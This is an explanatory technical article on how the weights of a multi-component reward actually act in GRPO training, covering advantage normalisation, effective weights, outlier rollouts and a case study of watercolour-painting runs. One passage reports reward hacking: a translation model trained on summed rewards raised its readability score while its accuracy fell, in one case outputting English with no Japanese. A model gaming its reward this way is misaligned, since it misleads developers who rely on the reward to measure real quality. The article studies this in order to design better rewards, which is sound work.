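# Choosing weights for a reward made of several components

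## How a weighted sum of rewards becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of language and image models use it late in training, for qualities that are easier for a program or a second model to check than for a person to demonstrate, such as whether code runs or whether people would prefer one picture to another. One scoring procedure seldom covers everything a developer cares about, so developers usually write several, multiply each score by a coefficient and add the results. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write Python using a weighted sum of seven scores, with coefficients from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test.

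The coefficients are usually a poor description of what the model learns from, although they may well describe what the developer wants, which here is for passing the tests to matter twelve times as much as the format. Means, variances and covariances are enough to explain why.

### Rollouts, groups and advantages

The model under training is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy, and its score is its reward. A reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so most methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's typical reward on that prompt. The difference is the rollout's advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the push is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

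PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard method, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another, so that the group's own average serves as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

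Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout i, $\mu$ is the average of the G rewards, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, calculated with G as the divisor. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage $A_i$. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, but groups of seven or eight are common in later work. The rest of the GRPO objective limits how far one batch can move the policy by clipping changes in probability and, in many versions, penalising drift from a reference model.

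Under this formula, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so they measure each rollout only relative to the others in its group. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the squared advantages average exactly one, however close together or far apart the rewards are. A group whose rewards range from 0.608 to 0.613 therefore gives advantages of the same typical size as a group whose rewards range from 0 to 1.

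The one exception is a group in which all rewards are equal. Then σ is zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the group provides no training signal. Programmers add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The code in *Lecture 4* of Lambert's course on post-training adds 0.0001, and his list of silent bugs includes these zero-spread groups.

### With and without the division

Subtracting the mean is uncontroversial, but dividing by σ is disputed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that the division skews training across prompts, because σ is small when nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, and dividing by it gives those prompts extra weight. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), uses $A_i = R_i - \mu$. It also removes a separate division by output length, which had made the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers.

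Dividing by the standard deviation σ of a group's rewards reduces the difference in update size between evenly split and lopsided groups. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the whole group's update has length σ times the contrast between its correct and incorrect rollouts, or σ² times that contrast without the division. If the contrast is equally large in both groups, a group of eight split 4–4 gets an update about 1.5 times as large as one split 7–1, compared with about 2.3 times without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, claims instead that GRPO pushes hardest on prompts that are almost decided, such as those split 7–1, and hardly at all on evenly split ones. The first half of that claim is right for a single rollout, since the lone dissenter in a 7–1 group gets an advantage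 of 2.65 in size, against 1 for every rollout in a 4–4 group, but the claim is wrong for the group as a whole.

Experiments mostly favour dropping the division by the group's standard deviation, but the evidence is limited. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.06 across tasks from removing it, on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally hurt final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. However, when Bay and Yearick ran both versions on 6,000 simulated prompts, the version with the division improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits it, stalled. Of the ten GRPO-style methods that Fontana, Simoni and colleagues tabulate in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement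 Learning* (2026), six divide by the group's standard deviation, so knowing that a model was trained with GRPO is not enough to tell what a small reward term did.

That argument is about how GRPO weights prompts relative to one another. When the reward has several components, the argument is also relevant to which component the model learns from.

### Splitting the total into shares

Call each reward signal in the sum a component, and the coefficient in front of it its nominal weight. The total reward of rollout i is

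$$R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,i}$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is the score of rollout i on component k. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so subtracting the group average gives

$$R_i - \mu = \sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \mu_k)$$

with $\mu_k$ the group's average on component k. Only departures from the average survive. If every rollout in the group scores 1 on a component, each bracket for that component is zero, and it drops out of the numerator. It drops out of σ as well, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the standard deviation alone. What it does change is the reported score, the average total reward that a developer watches during training, which it raises by its full nominal weight. A component on which nearly all rollouts now receive nearly the same high score is saturated. It may have taught the policy a great deal earlier on. From then on it mostly decorates the training curve.

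Short of saturation, what counts is the component's spread, its standard deviation within the group. One way to put a number on the result is to ask what share of the total's variance each component accounts for. Define the effective weight of component k as

$$e_k = \frac{w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

with the covariance and the variance both taken over the rollouts of one group. These shares sum to one, because covariance is additive:

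$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R) = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_k w_k r_k,\; R\Big) = \mathrm{Cov}(R,R) = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

The published literature contains the two halves of this quantity separately. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that when one sums first and normalises afterwards, GRPO in effect replaces each nominal weight $w_k$ by $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma$, where $\sigma_k$ is the component's spread. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between a component and the advantage. Multiply the two and the effective weight comes out. (Separate normalisation, which scales every component to unit spread before the sum, removes the factor $\sigma_k/\sigma$; the tool-calling and mathematics experiments put it to the test.)

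If the components are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to $w_k^2\sigma_k^2/\sigma^2$. Because the weighted spread is squared, a component with five times the weighted spread of another has twenty-five times its share. Ichihara and colleagues simulate this case with two equally weighted rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. The first has a share of 1/26, or just under 4 percent, and in their plots it hardly affects the advantage.

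Correlations between components also change their effective weights. The variance of the total is the sum of every component's own variance plus twice the covariance of every pair, and the definition above assigns half of each pair's contribution to each member. A component that tends to rise with a dominant one therefore gains some of the dominant one's share. A component that tends to fall when the dominant one rises loses share, and its effective weight can become negative, meaning that the update for this group on balance pushes against it. Hu and colleagues point out that positive correlations among components also increase σ, which shrinks the advantage of a rollout a given distance above the mean, while negative correlations do the opposite. In their example of four rollouts and three rewards, two small rewards are almost perfectly correlated and one large reward is nearly independent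 of both. The large reward's own variance still makes up 91.1 percent of the total variance.

Effective weight shows which component sets the advantages in a group, but not whether those advantages are useful for training. It measures variance in the reward, and some of that variance may be noise from which the policy can learn nothing. For example, a judge that scores responses by coin flip has a large spread, so it can have a large effective weight.

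### A group in which the judge decides

This example uses a reward with four components: a gate that checks whether the output is valid (nominal weight 0.05), a length term (0.05), a preference score from a model trained to predict which outputs people like (0.30), and a judge model that compares outputs (0.60). The weights come from the watercolour runs described next, but the scores are invented for the arithmetic.

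| Rollout | Gate | Length | Preference | Judge | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.449 | −1.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.760 | +1.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.611 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.622 | +0.10 |

The average total is 0.6105 and its standard deviation 0.110. Rollout 4 has the best preference score in the group and gets an advantage of 0.10. Rollout 2 has a preference score below the group's average and gets 1.36, because the judge liked it. The accounts by component look like this:

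| Component | Nominal weight | Spread | Share of the average total | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.05 | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| Length | 0.05 | 0.050 | 8% | 1.7% |
| Preference | 0.30 | 0.022 | 35% | 2.3% |
| Judge | 0.60 | 0.177 | 49% | 96% |

A developer who wrote 0.30 and 0.60 presumably wanted the preference score to count for half as much as the judge. In this group it counts for about a fortieth as much, because the preference scores are within 0.06 of one another while the judge's scores span half a point. The preference score would need a coefficient of about 4.7 to have the same weighted spread as the judge.

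The length term illustrates the effect of correlation. Its own variance accounts for only 0.05 percent of the total, but its effective weight is 1.7 percent because the rollouts with better length scores also happen to score better with the judge (the correlation is 0.71). If the four length scores were reversed, so that the rollout with the highest judge score had a worse length score, the term's effective weight would be −1.7 percent.

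This happens when one component has by far the largest weighted spread, and it occurs in real training. Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese on the plain sum of two rewards, one for translation accuracy and one for how easy the Japanese is to read. In the run whose spreads they plot, readability varied more within groups than accuracy did. GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. With a Llama model, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6 percent of the time, and one of the trained model's outputs was a simplified English sentence with no Japanese in it. This is reward hacking, a rise in the measured reward without improvement in what it was meant to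 measure. The judge still preferred the other two GRPO-trained models to their untrained versions.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, examined the gradient, which is the change that training applies. They combined a reward for agreement among a model's answers, which lies between 0 and 1, with a reward for the model's certainty, which has a larger scale. When they summed the two before normalising, the certainty reward dominated the gradient by about a factor of ten.

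### When the large terms tie

Now suppose that the judge gives all four rollouts the same score, 0.50. The preference score's share of the variance rises from 2.3 percent to 79 percent, and the length term accounts for the other 21 percent. If the preference scores also tie, at 0.71, the totals are 0.608, 0.613, 0.608 and 0.613, and the 0.005 difference comes entirely from length.

The standard deviation of those totals is 0.0025, and each total lies 0.0025 from the mean, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. The length term had almost no influence on the first group, but it alone determines the update for this one, at full strength. Without the small safety constant added to σ, the size of its coefficient would make no difference. The totals would differ by 0.05 at a coefficient of 0.5 and by 0.0005 at 0.005, but dividing by σ would give advantages of ±1 in both cases. With the constant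 of 0.0001 in Lambert's code, and the slightly larger standard deviation that PyTorch computes by default, the advantages are ±0.84 at a coefficient of 0.05 and ±0.64 at 0.005.

In this sense, "low-variance components dominate" is true if two conditions hold. The components with more weighted spread must tie, or very nearly tie, within the group, and the algorithm must divide by the group's standard deviation. The division scales every component's contribution within a group by the same factor, so their shares stay the same, but it changes the size of the tied group's advantages relative to those of other groups in the batch. Under Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, the length term would still account for 100 percent of the tied group's advantages, but they would be ±0.0025, compared with magnitudes of around 0.15 for the top and bottom rollouts of the first group.

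Dropping the division helps only as long as enough other groups still differ on something that matters. AdamW, the optimiser used in most GRPO-style training, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves AdamW's updates essentially unchanged. If nearly every group in a stretch of training were tied on the judge's score, the only gradients would be the tiny ones from length, and AdamW would scale them up.

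Ties are common where the main reward is a right-or-wrong check. Bay and Yearick calculate, from measured solve rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems, that 44 percent of groups of eight rollouts would be all right or all wrong. With that check as the only reward, those groups produce no update. If a length bonus of any size is added, each tied group in which lengths differ produces a full-strength update under GRPO, based only on length. When every answer in the group is correct, that update may make half of them less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that auxiliary rewards can give a correct rollout a negative advantage.

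### When one rollout fails outright

The reverse problem happens when a component that is normally saturated fails on a single rollout. Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight are valid, with totals from 0.70 to 0.76 in steps of 0.01. The eighth fails a validity check, which in this example sets its whole total to 0.

Among the seven valid rollouts alone, the standard deviation is 0.02. The best and worst differ by 0.06, or 3.0 advantage units, with the worst at −1.5 and the best at +1.5. Including the rejected rollout raises the standard deviation to about 0.24, which shrinks the same 0.06 difference to about 0.25 units. The rejected rollout gets an advantage of −2.64, and the seven valid ones get between +0.25 and +0.50. Training therefore encourages the worst valid output, which it would otherwise have discouraged, half as strongly as the best.

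*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses this effect for anomalous rewards in general. No advantage in a group of G can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. As an outlier becomes more extreme, its own advantage levels off near that limit, but the gaps between the other advantages keep shrinking. Scoring the rejected rollout at −1 instead of 0 would leave its advantage at −2.64 and shrink the gap among the valid ones to about 0.10. The harsher penalty would not discourage the rejected output any further, and it would remove most of the remaining distinction between good and mediocre outputs.

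The damage comes from letting the gate override the weighted sum. If the failure had only forfeited the gate's 0.05, for a rollout that otherwise deserved 0.73, the gap among the valid rollouts would have shrunk only from 3.0 to 2.4. How often the damage occurs depends on the failure rate. If one rollout in eight fails, independently of the rest, about two thirds of all groups of eight contain at least one failure. At a failure rate of 1 percent, fewer than 8 percent do. If the policy soon learns to pass the gate, the fine distinctions among valid rollouts are weakened only briefly, and learning to pass the gate first is arguably the right order. If the policy keeps failing occasionally, those distinctions continue to be weakened in every group that contains a failure.

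Without the division, the reject does not change the 0.06 gap, but subtracting the mean still makes all seven valid advantages positive.

### Scores, comparisons and what the curve leaves out

Two of the four components in the worked examples, the preference score and the pairwise judge's win rate, come from models. The preference score is pointwise, meaning that the model scores each output on its own. A pairwise judge instead picks the better of two outputs, and an output's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the output was compared with. Each rollout may be compared with a fixed pool of reference outputs, collected once and kept, in which case the average win rate can rise as the policy improves. The judge's column above is consistent with a pool of four reference outputs, against which the rollouts won one, three,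 two and two comparisons. Alternatively, each rollout may be compared with the others in its group. Each comparison then gives one win to one rollout, or half a win to each in a tie, so if every rollout is compared with every other, the win rates average exactly one half throughout training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that such a term cannot change the expected reward, but that GRPO still amplifies it by a factor of K/(K−1) for a group of K.

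A component's share of the reported score depends on its weighted average, while its influence on the update depends on how widely its weighted score varies among rollouts for the same prompt, relative to the other components. A large share of the score therefore doesn't imply a large influence on the update. In the first worked group, the preference score supplied 35 percent of the average total but only 2.3 percent of the variance. If every rollout's preference score rose by 0.10, the reported total would rise by 0.03 and no advantage would change. Conversely, a judge that compares rollouts within the group can strongly affect the update without changing the reported average. At a nominal weight of 0.60, it adds exactly 0.30 to the average total at every step, however much the policy learns from it. The training loss doesn't reliably show whether the policy is improving, let alone on which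 component, because advantages sum to zero in every group, as Fontana and colleagues point out.

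## The watercolour runs: moving weight from a preference score to a pairwise judge

On 23 August 2026 Surya Narreddi, a designer in Brooklyn, posted a video of watercolours that a language model had painted by writing code. By early September it had more than 1.5 million views. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes how the model was trained. Given a prompt such as "draw a peach hibiscus in watercolour", the model writes a complete JavaScript program, which a browser runs to produce a picture. A second model compares the picture with two reference paintings drawn at random from a hand-rated pool, and GRPO uses the verdicts to update the first model. A painting has no right answer to check against, so the hard part is designing the reward. Narreddi thinks that the model converges if the criteria are too rigid and drifts if they are too loose.

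Narreddi has not published his implementation, so the detailed numbers come from a reproduction. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) rebuilt the recipe for a single subject, a peach hibiscus, and released the environment, the reference paintings and the rollouts. It reports that Narreddi settled on weights of 0.05 for a validity gate, 0.05 for length, 0.60 for a pairwise judge and 0.30 for a preference score, but gives no reasons for them. It then trained three models with different weights on the judge and the preference score, to find out how far the judge could replace the preference score.

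The policy in all three runs was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open language model with 35 billion parameters. Training adjusted only a LoRA adapter, a set of about 30 million extra parameters attached to the model's layers. The model never sees its own paintings. It writes a program, usually about 150 lines long, and receives only the sum of the four reward components.

The model paints with p5.brush, a library that simulates textured paper and pigment that bleeds past the edge of a shape. The prompt permits ten of the library's 47 methods, and with those the model can paint only filled shapes. The library adds the bleed to every shape. Much of what makes the pictures look like watercolours is therefore common to every rollout in a group and cannot affect the advantages.

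### What the four components measure

The gate checks that the program runs, that it paints with p5.brush rather than plain drawing commands, that real pigment reaches the canvas, and that the picture contains nothing meant to trick the scorers, such as written text. The length term slightly favours longer programs. Together, the gate and the length term add at most 0.10 to the total.

The preference score comes from HPSv3, an open 7-billion-parameter model that takes an image and a description and predicts how much people would like the image. *HPSv3* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, trained it with a ranking loss that allows for uncertainty, to help it separate images of similar quality. The training data include 1.17 million annotated pairwise image comparisons, according to the paper. The score is pointwise and reflects the average taste of many people.

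HPSv3's raw output has no upper limit, so the environment squashes it into a score that approaches 1 without reaching it. The evidence is in HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-only*, the model card for the run without a judge on the project's Hugging Face page, which puts the ceiling on the total reward at 0.901 and states that a total of 1.0 would need an infinite HPSv3 score. If gate and length are at full marks, 0.901 corresponds to a squashed score of 0.89. The card does not give the formula, but with any increasing function that levels off at 1, the same raw improvement must eventually add less to the score. On a logistic curve, a common choice for this purpose, a small raw difference between two paintings produces a score difference about 40 percent smaller around 0.82 than around 0.56. The spread of squashed scores would then shrink as the paintings improved, even if the raw scores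 stayed equally far apart.

The pairwise judge is Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general vision model. It compares each painting with four references, following a written description of what to look for, such as bleeds, translucent washes and soft edges. Each comparison runs in both presentation orders to cancel out a simple bias towards one position. The painting's score is the share of comparisons it wins. If the judge always picked the first image, every painting would win one of its two comparisons with each reference and score 0.5, so the judge would not affect the advantages.

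The judge compares each painting with four references in two orders, which gives eight verdicts. If each counts equally, one extra win raises the judge's score by 0.125 and, at a weight of 0.60, adds 0.075 to the total. That is more than the whole range of the length term, and equals a difference of 0.25 in HPSv3 at a weight of 0.30. With the weights reversed, one extra win adds 0.0375, which equals a difference of about 0.06 in HPSv3.

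The references come from a pool of 178 paintings. Four open-weight models wrote p5.brush programs from openly licensed photographs of hibiscus flowers and revised them over three rounds of written feedback from a vision model. The article's author then looked at every final picture, chose which to keep, and sorted those into two tiers, "love" and "okay". Each draw takes two references from each tier, and a win counts the same against either. Narreddi's recipe uses only the top tier. The author included the lower tier so that a weak early policy would have some references it could beat.

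### A fixed pool of rivals

Each step consists of one group of eight rollouts, and the environment draws four new references per step, so all eight paintings are compared with the same four references. When the references are hard to beat, the paintings' win rates tend to fall together, and subtracting the group's average removes the shared part of the fall.

The reported reward has no such protection. With the judge's weight at 0.60, step 12 scored half a point below step 11, although the paintings looked similar. Hugging Face attributes most of the drop to the draw, which was the hardest of the run. To cause all of it, the draw would have had to lower the average win rate by 0.83, from nearly all wins to nearly all losses. The run's best group average, 0.888, came at step 53, while the last third of the run averaged 0.721. An easy draw could explain that peak just as well as an unusually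 good set of paintings. Step-to-step changes in the reward are a poor guide to progress, and averages over a few dozen steps are much safer.

Hugging Face describes GRPO as "mostly safe" from hard draws. It isn't completely safe because a draw can change the spread of the judge's scores as well as their average. If the references are so good that all eight paintings lose every comparison, or so weak that all eight win every one, the judge's scores tie and HPSv3 determines most of the update. For scores between 0 and 1 with average p, the variance cannot exceed p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The pool is therefore most useful when its paintings are about as good as the policy's.

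In two tests of 40 samples each, the untrained model won 32 and 29 percent of its comparisons, which left plenty of room for differences. By the last third of the run with the judge's weight at 0.30, the policy was winning 83 percent, and the maximum possible variance of the judge's score had fallen from about 0.21 to 0.14. A policy that kept improving against the same 178 paintings would eventually saturate this component. Hugging Face lists one idea it did not try, which is to shift the draw from easy references to hard ones as training advances, until only the "love" tier remains.

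The curator chose the reference paintings, but the vision model picks the winner of each comparison, guided by the written description and whatever preferences it already has. This doesn't fully support Hugging Face's view that the judge's term represents the curator's taste, because the pool is the judge's only standard, and that the policy will imitate what the pool contains. A painting gets full credit for beating a reference and none for losing to it, however closely the two resemble each other. A pool of ugly paintings would have made winning easier, but it would not obviously have taught the policy to paint ugly pictures. The pool could still steer the style if the judge treats the references as examples of what to look for. Testing that would require training on two different pools with everything else unchanged. The author did swap the pool during the early experiments, but the policy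 learned nothing in any of those runs, so they can't show whether the pool affects style.

### Flat curves with the wrong trainer settings

The early runs stayed flat because the learning rate was too low, not because of the reward. The author tried another pool, removed noise from the renderer and switched off the judge, but the curve did not move in any of the three experiments. The author found the cause by running a simple control task with no browser and no judges, on which the model finally learned.

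The author then changed four trainer settings. They raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and held it constant after a short warm-up, whereas under the earlier schedule most of it had decayed by the middle of a run. They also used a broader setting to apply the LoRA adapter to all forty of the model's layers, because the usual list of layer names did not fit this architecture and had covered only ten. The fourth change switched off GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

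The reward without a judge gives the clearest comparison, since it was flat with the old settings and rose with the new ones. This is good evidence that the settings were at fault. The successful run changed all four settings at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The other experiments would have to be repeated with the new settings to find out whether the rewards that looked flat earlier can also rise. The practical lesson for anyone comparing reward mixes is to check first that the trainer can learn from some easy reward, because with the original settings the author could have tried many weights and concluded that none worked.

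The division was removed because a single painting rejected by the gate shrank every other advantage in its group, through the outlier effect described earlier. The size of the problem suggests that a rejected painting lost most of its total reward, not just the gate's 0.05. Infrastructure failures made the problem worse, because the environment gave a painting a reward of 0 when its render timed out or a scorer returned no result. This happened to about 1.5 percent of rollouts across all runs and 5.2 percent in the worst run. If the failures were independent, about one group in nine contained at least one false zero on average, and about one in three did in the worst run. The environment now excludes the failed rollouts.

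The false zeros may not have been random, either. A single render took between 69 and 96 seconds, and the deadline was 90. Simulating bleeds and textures is slow on a machine without a graphics processor. If paintings with more pigment took longer to render, they may have received false zeros more often in the early runs. The full cause of the slow rendering is still unknown, so this is only a possibility.

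Without the division, the advantages shrank as the paintings became more alike. In the run without a judge, the average spread of the total reward fell from 0.262 in the first third to 0.153 in the last, and the typical advantage also fell by about 40 percent. Because these runs left out the division, they also did not meet one of the two conditions for a low-variance component to dominate.

No group in any run had identical rewards. Hugging Face offers this as a sign of health, but it is a weak one because HPSv3's score is continuous. Two different paintings would almost never get exactly the same total, even if the judge had tied on all eight.

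### Three mixes of the same two scores

The three runs are named for their weights. The judge-led run used Narreddi's mix, hps-led swapped the two large weights, and hps-only moved all of the judge's weight to HPSv3.

| | judge-led | hps-led | hps-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| HPSv3 weight | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Steps | 110 | 110 | 60 |
| Total reward, by thirds | 0.451, 0.647, 0.721 | 0.573, 0.740, 0.815 | 0.579, 0.637, 0.710 |
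| Judge score, first to last third | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.83 | none |
| HPSv3 score, first to last third | 0.56 to 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Paint coverage, first to last third | 0.11 to 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| Rollouts below 0.3, first to last third | 99 to 16 | 37 to 4 | 33 to 11 |
| Gain in average reward from better good paintings | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.03 |

The figures in the first two columns come from HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-judge-led* and *watercolour-grpo-hps-led*, and from the article. The author planned 200 steps for each of these two runs but stopped them at 110 to save computing time, while the rewards were still rising slowly. The hps-only run came first, to check that the pipeline could learn at all.

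All three runs improved, and the judge's score rose in both runs that used it, so it is unlikely that the judge's verdicts were mostly noise. Random verdicts would have produced an average win rate of about one half throughout training. Instead, the untrained model won about three comparisons in ten, and the trained ones won seven or eight. The judge was responding to something that training had changed, although the win rate alone does not show that this was artistic quality.

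In hps-only, the improvement came mainly from avoiding failures. The median painting's reward rose by 0.155 over the run, but the best painting of each step gained only 0.034. Hugging Face attributes three quarters of the rise in the average to the disappearance of bad paintings, the near-blank canvases and shapeless washes that scored below 0.3. On the model card, HuggingEnvs also attributes most of the gain to fewer failures, but gives different figures, 0.0290 from failing less often and 0.0017 from better paintings among those that rendered. These add up to less than a quarter of the run's rise of 0.131, so they cannot describe the same change, and the card does not explain the method.

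The two runs with a judge also stopped producing bad paintings, but more of their gain came from improvements to the good ones. By Hugging Face's figures, those improvements account for roughly 45 percent of the rise in judge-led and two thirds in hps-led. The article's explanation is that HPSv3's score stopped rising once it recognised petals around a centre and a stem, whereas further improvement could still win a painting more comparisons against the pool.

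The published averages also show how much each component contributed to the rise in the total. In judge-led, the judge's score rose by 0.34, which at a weight of 0.60 adds 0.204 to the total, about three quarters of the rise. HPSv3 added 0.063. In hps-led, the judge added 0.120 and HPSv3 added 0.114. The judge had half of HPSv3's nominal weight in that run but contributed slightly more to the rise, because its score started lower and rose twice as far. The gate and length terms together contributed about 0.07 to the total at both the start and end of every run, so they did not noticeably affect the rise.

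This breakdown does not give the effective weights, because the model cards don't report the spread of the judge and HPSv3 scores separately. If the two had equal spread and were uncorrelated, the judge would have accounted for about 80 percent of their combined variance in judge-led and 20 percent in hps-led. Blank canvases presumably scored badly on both, which would make the scores correlated and bring these shares closer to the nominal weights, reaching 67 and 33 percent if the correlation were perfect.

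Real groups also differed from the invented one, in which the preference score had a spread of only 0.022. In the first third of hps-only, the total reward had a spread of 0.262, which implies a spread of nearly 0.3 for HPSv3. The spread was this wide because early groups mixed recognisable flowers with near-blank canvases. While near-blank canvases were common, a preference score with a weight of 0.30 could have had real influence alongside a judge with a weight of 0.60. Calculating the spreads and correlations for each group in the published rollouts would settle whether it did.

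By contrast, the prompt asks for fifteen to thirty filled shapes, but the policies averaged between seven and nine. No component counted the shapes, and nothing else in the reward favoured paintings with more of them. The number of shapes had almost no correlation with reward, at most 0.14 in absolute value in any run, so training did not encourage the model to follow that instruction.

### How much the weights explain

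Hugging Face observes that the three curves line up with the judge's weight, with a heavier judge giving a lower start and a noisier climb. This comes close to treating the results as a dose-response curve, in which the model learns more of the curator's taste as the judge's weight rises, but that reading may go too far.

The judge-led run started lower mostly because of its weights. Before any training, the same base model scored 0.407 under the judge-led mix and 0.464 under the hps-led mix. Its paintings were no worse under the judge-led mix, but they scored higher on HPSv3 than against the pool, and that mix gives more weight to the comparison with the pool. HuggingEnvs states on the model card that absolute rewards are not comparable between mixes and suggests comparing the shapes of the curves instead. The shapes can also mislead, because the reward will tend to rise more steeply under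 a mix that emphasises a component with more room to improve.

The count of bad paintings has the same defect, because its threshold of 0.3 applies to the total reward. With about 0.07 from gate and length, a painting that lost every comparison would need an HPSv3 score of about 0.78 to reach the threshold in judge-led, but only about 0.39 in hps-led. The average HPSv3 score in the last third of judge-led was 0.77, so a painting of average appeal could count as bad there just because it lost to all four references. Part of the fall from 99 to 16 therefore comes from decent paintings beginning to win, and the counts do not show that judge-led started with nearly three times as many blank canvases as hps-led. Raw counts are also hard to compare across runs of different lengths. One third of a 110-step run is about 290 rollouts, while HuggingEnvs' *Open RL Environments* lists only 470 for the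 whole of hps-only. As rough proportions, rollouts below 0.3 fell from 34 to 5 percent in judge-led, from 13 to 1 percent in hps-led and from 21 to 7 percent in hps-only.

The separate scores allow a fairer comparison because their scale is the same in every run, and they contradict the dose-response reading. The hps-led run finished ahead on both. It won 83 percent of its comparisons against 70 percent for judge-led, although its reward gave those comparisons half the weight, and it reached 0.82 on HPSv3 against 0.77. Under the judge-led mix, the last third of the hps-led run would score about 0.82 and the last third of the judge-led run 0.72. HuggingEnvs describes judge-led as the run that optimises the curator's taste the hardest, which is true of the coefficients, but hps-led satisfied the judge more after 110 steps.

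Less weight on the judge could have produced more wins for at least two reasons. Early on, a poor painting and a slightly better one may both lose to every reference, so the judge scores them the same, while HPSv3 can still score the better one higher. This is consistent with the judge-led run, which stayed nearly flat for its first thirty steps. The judge's noise may also have slowed learning. HuggingEnvs calls the judge the noisiest term in the reward, and doubling its weight from 0.30 to 0.60 quadruples the variance that its random errors add. With only eight paintings per step, averaging does little to reduce the effect of those errors.

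Chance could also be responsible. The author trained only one model per mix, and two runs with identical weights might have differed by as much. A third of a run covers about 37 draws of references, which is enough to even out much of the chance in which references were drawn, but not the chance of an early breakthrough that later steps build on. The lack of repeats is understandable, since each long run took more than 32 hours at 15 to 18 minutes a step, but it leaves the order of judge-led and hps-led uncertain.

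Paint coverage is part of the evidence that giving the judge some weight is better than giving it none. Coverage is measured on the same scale whatever the weights, and no component rewarded it directly, except that the gate required some real pigment. It more than doubled in both runs with a judge but rose by only a third in hps-only. It rose more with the judge's weight at 0.30 than at 0.60, so the benefit did not grow steadily with the weight. More paint does not necessarily make a better painting, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the judge changed what the model produced.

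The different lengths of the runs weaken even this. The last third covers steps 41 to 60 in hps-only, but roughly steps 74 to 110 in the other runs. Coverage in hps-only had begun to rise faster, by 0.028 between its second and last thirds after only 0.008 before that, and its reward was climbing more steeply in the last 15 steps than over the whole run, so it may have stopped just as its progress was speeding up. However, Hugging Face calculates that its average would have levelled off at 0.771 if every painting had matched the good ones, and according to the model card's projection, it would have run out of bad paintings to eliminate near step 94. Another 50 steps would have shown whether the good paintings could improve without a judge.

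Some of the larger gain among good paintings may also come from the judge's win rate having more room at the top than the HPSv3 score. In hps-only the best single painting scored 0.869, close to the ceiling of 0.901, so the best paintings could not score much higher however much they improved, whereas a win rate can keep rising to 1. The extra room helps training, since the policy can learn only from improvements that change its reward, but it doesn't show that the judge detects quality that HPSv3 misses.

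Two easy tests would help. The first is to run the judge on the saved hps-only paintings, against the same references as the other runs. The published results include no judge scores for these paintings, so training on HPSv3 alone may also have raised the win rate. The second is to run the judge twice on the same painting. Hugging Face lists this check among its untried ideas, so we don't yet know how much of the spread in the judge's results comes from inconsistent judging. Neither test would show whether the result holds for other pictures, since every run produced paintings of the same flower.

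### One viewer's verdict

The article's author also judged the paintings by eye, and his opinion does not match the scores. He thought judge-led produced the most diverse and artistically interesting work. He found the hps-led watercolours convincing, but thought the best of them shared a soft, wet-on-wet look. He thought hps-only converged the most, with most of its paintings using the same colours. He writes that the paintings within each run all look similar, and attributes this to training against a pool built from one subject.

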